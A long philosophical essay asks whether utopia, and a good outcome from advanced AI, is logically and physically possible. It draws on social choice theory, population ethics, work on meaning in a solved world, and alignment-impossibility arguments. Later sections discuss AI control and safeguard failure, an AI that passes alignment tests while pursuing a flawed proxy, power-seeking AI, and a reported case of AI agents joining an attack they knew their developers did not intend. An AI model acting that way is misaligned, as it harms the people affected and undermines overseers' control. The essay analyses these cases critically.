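Ann and Cal prefer the free society to the equal one, Ann and Ben prefer the equal one to the traditional one, and Ben and Cal prefer the traditional one to the free one. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle in which each society loses to one of the others. Condorcet, whom Berlin criticised for believing in a harmonious world, described such cycles in 1785.

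Arrow asked whether some other rule could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes five requirements:

- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking of the options, never a cycle.
- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule can handle any individual rankings at all.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everybody prefers one option to another, the social ranking puts it higher.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is nobody whose preferences the social ranking always follows.
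- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the social ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five if there are at least three options and a finite group of at least two people.

Independence is the least obvious requirement, and many ordinary voting systems violate it. Suppose five people vote by giving 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. Three of them rank the societies free, equal, traditional, and the other two rank them equal, traditional, free. The equal society wins with 7 points to the free society's 6. If those two voters come to think less of tradition and change their ranking to equal, free, traditional, the free society wins with 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about whether freedom or equality is better.

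Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. If we could measure how much each person would gain or lose and compare these amounts between people, we could add them up. Partly for this reason, Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks Arrow's constraints may not apply to AI systems. He also mentions the need to give voters an incentive to be honest, but that requirement comes from a different theorem.

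### Adding people

Knowing everyone's exact welfare would not settle every comparison, because some futures contain more people than others. Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox shows the difficulty. Suppose 100 people have superb lives, at 100 on a scale where anything above 0 is worth living. It is hard to see how adding another 100 people at 40 would make things worse, since the new people are glad to be alive and the first group is unaffected. Replacing this population with 200 people at 80 then looks like an improvement, since average welfare rises from 70 to 80 and the inequality disappears. So a future with 200 people at 80 seems no worse than one with 100 people at 100.

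We can repeat these steps. Adding 200 people at 20 and then levelling everyone to 60 gives 400 people at 60. Eventually the population is enormous and everyone's life is barely worth living, but each step seemed harmless. Parfit gave the name "the Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that such a population could be better than one full of superb lives.

Someone might escape by finding fault with a particular step. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius closed off many of these exits by stating the assumptions as general conditions and proving that they conflict. Eckersley sets out the simplest of his theorems, which has four conditions, each of them holding other things equal:

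- *Quality*: there is at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- *Inequality aversion*: take any group of well-off people, any lower level of welfare, and any level in between. There is some larger number of people at the lower level such that putting everyone at the level in between would be at least as good.
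- *Egalitarian dominance*: if two populations are the same size, one of them is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.
- *Dominance addition*: making the existing people better off and adding people with positive welfare doesn't make a population worse.

To see the conflict, let P be the population that the quality condition guarantees, and suppose it consists of 100 people at 100. Suppose also that 10,000 is a large enough number of people for the inequality aversion condition. (If it isn't, a larger number will do.)

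| Population | Who is in it | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| P | 100 people at 100 | |
| Q | The same 100 people at 101, plus 10,000 people at 1 | At least as good as P, by dominance addition |
| R | 10,100 people at 2 | At least as good as Q, by inequality aversion |
| S | 10,100 people at 3 | Better than R, by egalitarian dominance |

So S is better than P. But everyone in S has very low welfare, so the quality condition implies that P is at least as good as S. Any complete and consistent ranking of populations must therefore violate at least one of the four conditions.

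People who want the greatest total welfare give up quality, since the total is 10,000 in P and 30,300 in S. Some philosophers defend this choice and accept the Repugnant Conclusion. People who want the highest average welfare give up dominance addition, since the average falls from 100 in P to about 2 in Q. Their view also implies that adding one horribly tortured person can be better than adding many people with good lives. If 1,000 people are at 100, adding another 1,000 at 50 lowers the average to 75, while adding one tortured person at −1,000 lowers it only to about 98.9.

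### Why an excellent outcome can still exist

Sen, Arrow and Arrhenius proved their results mathematically, so no future technology will get around them. But the proofs show only that their axioms, which are all conditions on how to rank outcomes or choose between them, can't all be satisfied together. None of the three proved that an excellent outcome is impossible.

The Prude and the Lewd could both have wonderful lives, whoever ends up with the book. Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, so it applies equally whether people are choosing between three paradises or three prisons. One of the populations in Arrhenius's theorem consists entirely of people with superb lives, and nothing about that population is contradictory. The contradiction arises only from trying to rank it against all the others while respecting all four conditions.

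The theorems still matter for deciding which outcome counts as *best*. Compare a future with ten billion superb lives and one with ten trillion lives that are merely good. Most people would be delighted with either of them if the alternative were extinction. But someone who cares about total welfare may think the smaller future has only a tiny fraction of the larger one's value, far below the 90% that Moorhouse and MacAskill require of a near-best future. Someone who cares about average welfare will prefer the smaller one. (Disagreements like this are also one reason why near-best futures may be rare.)

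### AI systems without a single objective

Choosing between these conditions becomes more urgent when someone has to program a ranking into a machine. Engineers often give an AI system an objective function, which is much the same as the utility functions that Spizzirri criticises. Eckersley argues that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have one. This includes ordinary systems such as a program that allocates doctors' time, which has to trade the length of some people's lives against the quality of others' and may violate one of the conditions without anyone noticing.

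Training the system on human judgments doesn't solve the problem. If people compare P, Q, R and S two at a time, their preferences may well form the cycle that Arrhenius described, and any scores the system derives from their answers will contradict some of them. Combining several objectives doesn't solve it either. A fixed weighting of total and average welfare might look sensible for today's population, but if the population grew much larger, the total would count for far more than the average.

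Eckersley therefore proposes to treat the theorems as evidence of uncertainty, and he gives two ways of building that uncertainty into a system.

One is a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that leaving only one pair unranked is never enough to escape a cycle. Suppose an AI declines to compare P with S but accepts the other three comparisons. Those three imply that S is better than P, which ranks the pair anyway. The AI must also leave at least one other pair unranked, such as Q and R.

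The other is to assign probabilities, so that an AI might be 70% sure that one outcome is better than another. Eckersley proves that in a cycle with *n* steps, the AI must think at least one of the *n* conditions has a probability of 1/*n* or more of being violated. This is because every complete ranking violates at least one condition, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and they can't all be smaller than 1/*n*. For the four conditions above, the AI must think at least one has a 25% or greater chance of being violated, however it spreads its doubt among them.

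Eckersley suggests that an uncertain AI could take the action most likely to be best if that action is far enough ahead, and otherwise ask a human. He concedes that no option for handling a tie is ideal. Asking a human seems sensible for a hospital, but the human faces the same theorem, and doing nothing also has consequences. Uncertainty does still keep the AI from sacrificing the same condition every time with complete confidence.

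He also hopes that it would make powerful AI systems safer. He conjectures that a powerful system that is certain of an open-ended goal will nearly always try to disempower everyone who might get in its way. He also conjectures that a system with uncertain goals won't, unless other agents are likely to threaten a wide range of goals. He hasn't proved either conjecture, and the second is doubtful because money and power are useful for most goals, so an AI that is unsure which of several goals to pursue might still seek a lot of both.

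## Whether a life without problems could be good

The theorems about ranking outcomes do not rule out a society in which everyone has a wonderful life. Some critics doubt that this is possible, because they think a life without problems would be bad, however pleasant. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the Savage rejects a life of comfort and claims the right to be unhappy, and even to catch typhoid.

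The objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A good life needs struggle, unmet needs or limits.
2. Life in utopia has none of these.
3. Therefore life in utopia is not good.

If the first premise is true because of what "a good life" means, a utopia full of good lives is a contradiction. But the premise is vague about what a good life needs. A climber needs a mountain, a nurse needs patients, and perhaps everyone needs to know that they will die. A society could get rid of illness and keep its mountains, so these needs have to be examined one at a time.

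### Nothing left to do but play

In *The Grasshopper*, a philosophical dialogue first published in 1978, Suits (2005) imagines a world in which people can order a house by thinking of it, and nobody has to do anything for the sake of something else. The hero, the grasshopper from Aesop's fable who played all summer while the ant worked, argues that people in such a world would spend their time playing games, and that playing games is therefore the best thing anyone can do.

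Suits's definition of playing a game, "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", includes serious work as well as pastimes. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, follows rules that forbid the easiest way of getting it there, and accepts those rules because there would be no golf without them. A farmer who harvests by hand is playing a game if he owns a machine but leaves it in the barn because he enjoys the challenge, but not if he can't afford one. In Suits's utopia, carpentry, farming and scientific research all become games, since a machine could always do them faster.

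The second premise is then false about struggle, because utopians can struggle as much as they like and are spared only the struggles they didn't choose. The remaining doubt is whether a chosen struggle has any value.

In the first half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, Hurka argues that achieving something difficult is good in itself. He thinks building up a business is an achievement and tying a shoelace usually isn't, largely because building up a business is harder. He offers a deliberately artificial model in which each goal a person achieves is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal they achieved as a means to it.

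Suppose Ann makes a wedding cake. She has to make the sponge and the icing, and each takes two smaller steps. Each goal is worth 1, plus 1 for every goal that led up to it, so the four steps are worth 1 each, the sponge and the icing 3 each, and the cake 7, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated tasks would be worth 7, and a cake that Ann got by pressing a button would be worth 1. These figures would be the same whether or not a machine could have made the cake. Hurka adds that loving a good thing for what makes it good is a further good, so Ann's life goes better still if she enjoys baking because it is hard.

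Hurka doesn't accept that games are the highest good, since he thinks many other activities are worth as much. *The Grasshopper's Error* (2015) defends the bolder view that the best life is one that a person plays as a game, and that the game is better if everyone in it is a player. Suits himself raised a doubt near the end of the dialogue, where the Grasshopper imagines utopians who realise that their carpentry and science are only games and decide that such a life isn't worth living.

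### Running out of things to want

Bernard Williams thought that any life would become intolerably boring if it went on long enough. His 1973 essay *The Makropulos Case* takes its example from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos has taken an elixir that stops her ageing, and she has been 42 for 300 years. Everything bores her, so she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams argues that people go on living for the sake of what he calls categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a novel or see a daughter grow up. These desires give you a reason to stay alive, whereas wanting a comfortable bed tonight only matters if you are going to be alive tonight. He also argues that if Elina's character stays the same, she will eventually have had every experience that could matter to someone like her. If her character keeps changing so that new things matter, it's unclear why she should care now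 about the stranger she will become.

Critics have attacked both halves. Many pleasures don't fade with repetition. Bostrom writes, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes from his book, that someone's 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on their 200th birthday, may be as good as one they drank a century earlier. The philosopher Jeremy Wisnewski has argued that even a dead categorical desire can revive, as when someone returns to the piano after decades away, though others doubt that his examples prove it. As for the second half, people already change enormously between the ages of 5 and 50, and a five-year-old would be unwise to refuse to grow up because their adult self won't care about dinosaurs.

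Technology could also remove the capacity for boredom, but Williams anticipated something like this. He held that a person who is never bored may not be noticing enough. His claim is then about what deserves our interest, and a brain implant couldn't settle that question.

More recent defenders of Williams make weaker claims. Hauskeller, in *When Death Comes Too Late* (2021), grants that people may never run out of things to live for. Gorman concludes that some people with special psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. If Gorman is right, boredom depends on human psychology, so it can't make immortality contradictory.

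The argument also applies only to living forever, and a utopia needn't force anyone to do that. Gorman's warning about betting is a good reason not to take an elixir that never wears off, but a much weaker reason not to take one that people have to renew each year, because they can stop, as Elina did.

### Purpose when nobody needs your help

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* concerns a harder problem than boredom. In his review, Matthew Hammerton explains the book's distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs, and people need a culture that teaches them to use their leisure well. Under deep redundancy, even self-improvement becomes pointless, because tiny robots could exercise your body while you slept and an AI could write French directly into your brain.

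Technology could give people without problems the feeling that their lives have meaning, but that feeling might be mistaken. Astral Codex Ten presents Bostrom's answer to this worry as a series of goods for people with increasingly strict ideas about what counts as cheating.

| What someone insists on | What a solved world could still provide |
|---|---|
| Feeling good | Safe, varied and intense bliss |
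| Enjoying something outside their own head | Art and science, with improved powers of appreciation |
| Pleasures that don't run out | Tea, walks and conversation |
| A real chance of failing | Sports, games and mountains |
| Making a difference to somebody | Purposes that other people create for them |
| A difference that nobody staged for their benefit | Religious ritual, or honouring the wishes of the dead |

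The oddest suggestion is that people could create purposes for each other. Suppose Ann pledges to be miserable unless Ben climbs Everest, and alters her brain so that she can't break the pledge. Ben's climb now really matters to her. Ann has a reason to agree to this, because giving Ben a purpose is a way for her to make a difference too. The reviewer finds this gimmicky, but thinks that playing in a World Cup your community cares about would be a more natural version. People could also compete for positional goods, such as winning that World Cup, which no machine could give to everyone.

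The reviewer also doubts that sport would survive. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could calculate in advance how much each weightlifter would lift, and the result would depend on who had missed a training session for something like their mother's funeral. That would spoil the suspense, but it wouldn't reduce the value of the achievement in Hurka's model, where Ann's cake would be worth 17 even if everybody knew she would succeed.

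Ritual has a similar weakness. If a superintelligence worked out which religion was true, going to church might feel like a mere obligation. Honouring the dead seems safer, because a machine can't fulfil a grandmother's wish to be remembered by her descendants.

Bostrom briefly suggests zones where utopia doesn't apply. A climber who fell into a crevasse there could die, because no machine would come to the rescue. The reviewer likes this idea best but sees a difficulty. The climber might change their mind and call for help, so someone would have to decide beforehand whether to answer.

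Bostrom accepts that lives in a solved world would lack something the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory requires for meaning, because people's efforts would no longer produce anything of value. He replies that people could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have better opportunities to do so than now. On his own theory of meaning, that can be enough for a meaningful life. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend this theory against its rivals or say how much pleasure and beauty would make up for a loss of meaning. Without that comparison, the list of such goods shows only that a solved world would contain many good things.

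### Better problems instead of none

Bostrom looks for goods that could survive without problems, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky would rather keep some problems. Yudkowsky calls his approach fun theory, and LessWrong's *Fun Theory* describes its aim as letting people enjoy life when all their needs are easily satisfied.

Yudkowsky (2009), in *31 Laws of Fun*, advises anyone designing a utopia to imagine a typical day there after the initial excitement has worn off. A poor peasant would be thrilled to hear he never had to work again, but might feel differently two months later. Making a video game easier doesn't always make it better, so Yudkowsky would replace drudgery with better challenges. People should keep meeting new things, get smarter at a pace that lets them absorb what they have learned, and do things with their own brains and hands. Their choices should have lasting consequences,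 because a series of video games doesn't make a life story, however brilliant each game is. Mistakes could still hurt, but in proportion. Touching a hot stove might cause a blister, but glancing away for two seconds shouldn't put anyone in a wheelchair for life.

One of the laws counts against both Suits and Bostrom. Yudkowsky thinks a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to people who refuse to use it. If he is right, the farmer who works by hand with a machine in the barn can't get what his grandfather, who had no machine, got from working the same field. Astral Codex Ten points out that climbers already know they could hire a helicopter to the top of Everest, and they climb anyway. That is some evidence against Yudkowsky, but today's climbers can't summon a perfect rescue at any moment. The effect may depend on how easy the shortcut is. If so, a society could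 keep challenges feeling real by making shortcuts slow or difficult, without abolishing them.

Yudkowsky also holds that humans shouldn't have to compete on equal terms with vastly superior minds. This is relevant to Schwitzgebel's forecast that growing populations of AI systems would compete for finite resources. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* uses the forecast to answer the worry about purpose, arguing that people who had to keep competing with other superintelligences for resources would not be like bored, spoiled children. But this answer gives people a purpose only by denying that the world would be solved. An ordinary human might also find the competition hopeless, in which case having something to strive for would be little comfort.

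Fun theory contradicts the second premise of the original argument, because a utopia built on it would contain difficulty, risk and some pain. But it doesn't prove that such a utopia is consistent. Yudkowsky leaves satisfying all the theory's laws at once as an exercise for the reader.

### Why described utopias put readers off

Even readers who accept all this may dislike every utopia they have read about. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggests this is because utopias are hard to describe appealingly. He says they tend to sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because it is hard to describe many ways of life at once, and alien because people value things about their present lives that they can't easily name. One of his examples is *Walden Two*, a novel about a community whose members work four hours a day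 and spend the rest of their time on music, chess or tennis. Each detail sounds like an improvement, but Karnofsky found himself picturing fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain.

He also ran a small poll through the survey service Positly, asking several hundred people to rate descriptions of utopia on a five-point scale. Some descriptions came from existing writings, and he wrote others himself. No utopia averaged as high as 4. The most popular let people do whatever they liked as long as they didn't interfere with anyone else. One that centred on government scored very low, though most respondents were on the political left. Single features scored much higher than whole societies. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all scored 4.5 or more.

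The poll is weak evidence about what people want. The winning description also included wealth, close friendships and happiness, so its score doesn't show how much people cared about freedom. An average can also hide how many people loved a utopia. If 60% of people gave it 5 and 40% gave it 2, it would average 3.8.

People may like a society's individual features more often than the whole society because each added feature is another thing they could dislike. If a description has ten features and each independently suits 90% of readers, only about 35% will like all ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). This is a reason to let people live in different ways, as Nozick proposed, but not a reason to think that no good society exists.

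Karnofsky's sequel, *Visualizing Utopia*, describes a range of worlds. At one end is a world like ours but without cancer, which hardly anyone would object to or find inspiring. At the other is permanent bliss, which many people find horrifying. In between is a world where people make far more ambitious art and games but still have careers, rivalries and disappointments. Karnofsky also imagines a waiting room with a door to each world, where people choose a door and decide in advance how they can change their minds later. He finds this arrangement more satisfying than any of the worlds themselves.

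The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who also argues that utopia is physically possible, distinguishes concrete utopias from sublime ones. A concrete utopia has specific, human-scale details, such as his friend's hope of sitting on a giant pile of pizza and playing video games all day. Carlsmith worries more that such visions are too small than that they are unappealing. He borrows Bostrom's comparison to apes who are considering whether to become human and list plenty of bananas among the advantages.

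A sublime utopia is described in a way that emphasises how far it exceeds our understanding. This avoids the apes' mistake, but the description can become so vague that nobody wants the utopia. Carlsmith suggests starting from the best moments of one's own life and imagining going much further in the same direction. This gives the vision some content, but it assumes that people could value experiences far beyond any they have had. Carlsmith concedes that our values may not extend that far.

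### Is a failure of imagination evidence?

In *Archaeologies of the Future*, Jameson distinguishes the claim that nobody can imagine a radically different society from the claim that attempts to build one end in violence. People sometimes treat the first claim as a reason to think that no good society is possible. That reason is weaker the more often people would fail to imagine a good society even if one were possible.

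Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a wonderful world is possible. If it isn't, all attempts to describe one convincingly will fail. Even if it is, you think there is a 90% chance that they will all fail, for the reasons Karnofsky gives. Learning that they have all failed should then lower your confidence only slightly, to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5), or about 47%. If you had put the chance of failure at 50% instead of 90%, your confidence should fall to 33%.

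Astral Codex Ten's reviewer thinks a fair test of Bostrom's vision is whether anyone could write a story about happy, meaningful lives in it, and isn't sure they could write one themselves. There is good reason to expect such stories to fail, because storytellers need conflict. But a world that makes a poor novel may not be a poor place to live, just as a happy marriage can make a dull story without being dull for the couple.

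People have also been poor judges of distant societies. Karnofsky thinks most people from 1,000 years ago would think a description of today's world was of a horrible dystopia, and Yudkowsky says much the same of Benjamin Franklin. Both assume that today's world is better, which someone who sided with Franklin could dispute. If they are right, horror at a description is weak evidence against the society it describes. But that doesn't justify utopians ignoring complaints, because a plan that horrifies people may in fact be horrible.

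### What a solved world has to lack

Hurka thinks Suits's utopia would lack something good. A farmer today feeds people who would otherwise go hungry. According to Hurka, doing good for others makes the farmer's work better in itself, as well as useful, and is why we admire Nelson Mandela more than a chess champion. Utopians could farm with the same skill, but their work would lack this value because nobody would go hungry without it.

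No technology could restore necessary work to a world where no human work is necessary, because that would be a contradiction. If necessary work is a genuine value, perfect harmony is contradictory for a reason Berlin didn't give, since it would have to meet every need and also leave some for people to meet. A solved world is still consistent, because its definition doesn't promise people necessary work.

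A utopia without necessary work would lack something good, but whether that makes it undesirable depends on how much the missing good is worth. Hurka thinks such a utopia could still be better on balance than any world with necessary work. He cites the philosopher G. E. Moore, who observed that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain. Few people would hurt a child so that someone else could be compassionate. Similarly, if the good of curing malaria outweighed the harm of the disease, doctors would have a reason to spread it.

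The malaria example doesn't settle whether minor needs are worth keeping. People might reasonably prefer to live in a town where neighbours have to help each other carry sofas, rather than one where a robot does it. If the town banned the robot, the sofas would still need carrying, so the help would meet a real need. A near-best future could leave people with many such needs.

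## Whether a good outcome from advanced AI is impossible or only unlikely

A society full of good lives can be logically consistent but impossible to bring about. Anyone who hopes advanced AI will create such a society therefore needs some reason to think it is physically possible, and several critics claim to have shown that it isn't.

The simplest way to show that something is possible is to give an example of it. We know that a country can abolish slavery because many have. If there is no example yet, people can argue from similar things that exist. Someone who has ridden a bicycle with two seats has good reason to think that one with three is possible, because it only needs more of the same parts. This kind of argument gets weaker as the proposed thing differs more from what exists. A bicycle with two hundred seats, for instance, couldn't get round a corner. Being able to imagine something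 is even weaker evidence that it is possible. People can imagine a mathematician announcing the largest prime number, even though there is no largest prime.

### From the best moments to a whole society

Carlsmith uses both methods. He starts with the best experiences anyone has had, such as moments of great joy, love or beauty. Because these have happened, life can be at least that good, and he thinks this amounts to a proof.

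Carlsmith then argues that such experiences are far from the best possible. They happen in a brain, which has about 100 billion neurons, runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at a few hundred metres per second at most. Physics allows far more. Small changes in brain chemistry dramatically change how life feels, and differences in brain size and structure separate humans from mice. It would be a strange coincidence if a human brain could have the best possible experience. Carlsmith says we "basically know" this, though he grants that it isn't strictly proved.

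He concludes that humanity could build utopia, given enough patience and wisdom. But this requires a further step, from showing that wonderful moments are possible to showing that a whole society could be wonderful. A sprinter can run 100 metres in under ten seconds, but nobody can keep up that pace for a marathon. Similarly, an hour of joy doesn't show that a lifetime of it is possible, since joy might depend on a contrast with ordinary days. And even if each person could have a wonderful life, it might not be possible for everyone to have one at the same time.

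Carlsmith partly fills the gap by suggesting that we extrapolate from the best relationships and communities as well as the best experiences. He expects utopia to have its own frictions, problems and limits, so he isn't trying to show that perfect harmony is possible. Technology might also remove some of the obstacles, since tiredness and boredom depend on how our brains work now. A society of very good lives would break no known law of nature. The step from moments to societies is therefore reasonable, but someone could accept everything Carlsmith says about moments and still be much less confident about societies.

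### No test for every program

Some critics accept that a very good society is possible but deny that superintelligent AI could be part of it. Their most rigorous arguments start from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s. According to the theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no general procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it behaves that way.

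*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies this to alignment, which roughly means that an AI system does what people intend or value. If the system can in principle run any program, no general procedure can determine whether it is aligned on every possible input.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives an informal version of the reasoning that is easier to follow. Suppose Ann has a verifier that correctly determines whether any program is aligned. Ben writes a program that runs Ann's verifier on the program's own code, then misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves perfectly if it is "misaligned". The verifier is wrong either way, so no such verifier can exist.

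This shows that no method settles every case, but good cases may still exist, and people may be able to recognise some of them. Mathematicians have proved that no method can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. But anyone can check that x² + y² = 25 has one, because 3² + 4² = 25. Melo and colleagues draw the same conclusion about AI, arguing that engineers could build an endless supply of provably aligned systems by combining a few components with proven properties in ways that preserve those properties.

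Rice's theorem can't be used to argue that aligned programs don't exist, because it applies only to properties that some programs have. If every program were misaligned, answering "no" every time would be a perfectly reliable test for alignment. Similarly, the result in the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) implies that safe programs exist, because a rulebook can fail to certify a safe program only if there is one.

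*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem says that if a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for arithmetic, and can be listed by a computer, then some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from it. Mathematicians can still prove other statements, such as that there are infinitely many primes. To rule out a proof that a particular AI is aligned, someone would have to show that "this AI is aligned" is one of the undecided statements.

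The replies have limits, though. A program that answers every question with "no comment" may count as aligned, but it would be no use for goals such as curing diseases. Melo and colleagues also assume that someone has already written a formula that correctly judges which outputs are acceptable, and they regard writing it as the main practical difficulty. Finally, a question can have an answer that would take too long to work out. A system whose inputs are only 300 bits long, less than a line of text, has 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no one could check them one at a time.

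Großmann (2026) makes a more careful claim in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. Despite the title, he accepts that people can solve narrow, well-specified alignment problems, and that the theorems concern the worst case. He denies that anyone can reliably guarantee alignment for a system that operates in an open-ended world. But people often get good outcomes without a guarantee. For example, most bridges stay up even though no one can guarantee that they will survive every possible load.

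### Total control and good outcomes

Another argument is that human control over a more capable agent is a contradiction. Suppose a machine always knows better than Ann how to run a hospital. When they disagree, either it does what she says and its better judgment is wasted, or it follows its own judgment and she isn't in control. So she can't have both complete control and the full benefit of its judgment.

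Even perfect obedience can be contradictory. If Ann tells a machine to open the window and Ben tells it to keep the window shut, it can't obey both of them. A single person can also give an order that is impossible to obey, such as "Disobey this order". Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, mentions conflicting and paradoxical orders as reasons not to want a machine that follows orders exactly.

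These contradictions are real, but they rule out only total control. Patients know less than their surgeons and can still decide whether to have an operation. They control the goal and leave the method to someone more capable. This arrangement can fail if a surgeon misleads a patient about the risks, but it is not contradictory.

Total control is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good outcome. A tyrant with a perfectly obedient superintelligence would have total control, but the outcome could still be bad. Großmann argues that even well-aligned systems can do harm in combination. If every fishing boat had an AI that helped its owner catch more fish, each owner would get exactly the help they asked for, but together they would wipe out the fish.

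Großmann also points out that people's values change over time and that AI systems may help to change them, so a system could come to meet people's standards by changing those standards. In that case, universal approval would be poor evidence that things had gone well. He concludes that AI safety needs continual work by institutions as well as engineers. This is a good objection to treating alignment as a problem to be solved once and for all, but it doesn't show that the continual work must fail.

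### Must every safeguard fail in the end?

Some critics grant that the first superintelligent systems might be safe but think they can't stay safe. Remmelt Ellen, who campaigns to restrict AI development and builds on the work of the philosopher Forrest Landry, gives an evolutionary version of this argument. Machines need conditions that would kill people, such as the extreme heat and toxic chemicals used to make computer chips. Once machines can maintain and copy themselves, components whose side effects help produce more of them will spread, even if no machine intends it. Ellen argues that this process will eventually make the Earth suitable for machines and wipe out humans.

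Critics of the argument reply that intelligent beings often resist doing what would benefit them materially. For example, most Hindus in India have refused for many centuries to eat their cows. They add that machines could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen answers that a few thousand years is very short in evolutionary terms, that cows need much the same environment as people, and that some machines would stay behind even if others left.

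The argument depends on whether the risk can fall over time. If a set of safeguards has a 1% chance of failing every year, the safeguards have a 0.99⁵⁰⁰ chance of lasting 500 years, or less than 1%, and are certain to fail eventually. But if people, or the machines themselves, keep improving the safeguards, the risk might halve every year, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on. These risks add up to no more than 2% even over an infinite future, so there would be at least a 98% chance that the safeguards never fail.

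The risk might also fall more slowly, to 1/2 of 1% in the second year, 1/3 of 1% in the third, and so on, reaching 1/*n* of 1% in year *n*. The safeguards would then be certain to fail eventually, but they would have about an 81% chance of lasting a billion years. Most people would count a billion good years as a good outcome.

To show that disaster is inevitable, then, Ellen has to show that the risk can't fall fast enough. He argues that layers of backup work for aircraft software because engineers know in advance what has to be kept safe, whereas machines that learn keep changing in ways their original safeguards weren't designed for. He adds that no intelligence can keep track of all the effects its parts have on the world. That is surely true, but a thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking every molecule in it. Whether safeguards could do something similar for a whole civilisation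 of machines is an open and worrying question, and logic can't settle it. Ellen can fairly reply that restricting AI would be justified even if the problem were insoluble only in practice.

Yampolskiy sets a different standard, which is complete safety. He concludes that the best people can hope for is "Safer AI", never 100% safe AI, and he thinks this isn't good enough when humanity's existence is at stake. But whether a risk is worth taking depends on its size and on the alternatives, and a risk of one in a billion is very different from one in two. Yampolskiy deliberately analyses the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves average cases for later work. At the other extreme, he says, a program that only plays tic-tac-toe is fully controllable.

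He also complains that nobody has proved that the control problem can be solved. That is a reason for doubt, but like Berlin's similar point about harmony, it doesn't prove impossibility. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky warns that "impossible" can mean either proved impossible from stated axioms or just "I can't see any way to do that." He adds that calling friendly AI impossible in theory is a claim about every mind anyone could design, so a single counterexample would refute it.

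### An aligned superintelligence that nobody can find

There is a quick argument that such a counterexample exists. It is what mathematicians call a nonconstructive existence proof, which shows that something exists without identifying it. For example, London has about nine million people and everyone has fewer than a million hairs on their head, so at least two Londoners must have exactly the same number of hairs, although we can't tell from this argument who they are.

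If a machine runs for a limited time and has a finite number of possible inputs and outputs, a table of its responses to each series of inputs completely describes its behaviour. Only finitely many such tables exist, so as long as the ranking of their results contains no cycles, at least one table leads to results that no other table beats. If those results are very good, a machine that follows the table is in effect an aligned superintelligence, however it works internally.

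The proof assumes that some series of outputs would lead to a very good future. Ellen denies this, so the proof can't be used against him. It does show that being a machine, or being more capable than humans, doesn't rule out good behaviour.

It also doesn't help anyone find the right table, and the fact that the table exists is no reason to expect that someone will. A machine that takes the answers to ten yes-or-no questions and outputs yes or no has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables, a number with 309 digits. For a machine that dealt with the real world, even one table would be too big to store, so someone would have to find a compact program that behaved the same way.

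Pessimists can also mistake a possible outcome for a likely one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that, for a wide class of tests and environments, an AI can pass its alignment tests and still cause a catastrophe by pursuing a flawed substitute for what people value. The paper acknowledges that, on an optimistic reading, this shows only that catastrophic substitutes exist, not that they are likely to arise.

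The behaviour of actual systems is better evidence about likelihood. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into a 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Some of the agents recognised that the attack was outside what their developers intended and joined in anyway. That should make people more worried about how advanced AI will turn out, but it doesn't show that a good outcome is impossible.

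### What people can't do and what they won't do

A good outcome that breaks no law of logic or physics could still be infeasible. *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (Brennan and Southwood, 2007) contrasts someone with no medical knowledge who attempts brain surgery with a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed instead of watching his daughter's hockey game. Only the surgery is infeasible, because the father would succeed if he tried.

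If an outcome happens only when somebody tries for it, its probability is the chance that they try multiplied by the chance that they succeed if they try. Suppose the father has a 1% chance of trying and is sure to succeed if he does, while the would-be surgeon is sure to try and has a 1% chance of success. Both outcomes have a probability of 1%. Nagging the father could raise his probability of success to nearly 100%, but it won't help the would-be surgeon, who is already sure to try.

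Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, separate two tests. An outcome fails the categorical test if a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or nature, rules it out. The comparative test is how likely an attempt is to succeed, given soft constraints such as a country's economy, institutions and culture. Silva (2019) argues in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* that feasibility also depends on who is acting. American senators can do far more to pass a healthcare bill than a group of volunteers with day jobs can. Similarly, an outcome from AI that no single engineer could secure might be feasible for several governments acting together.

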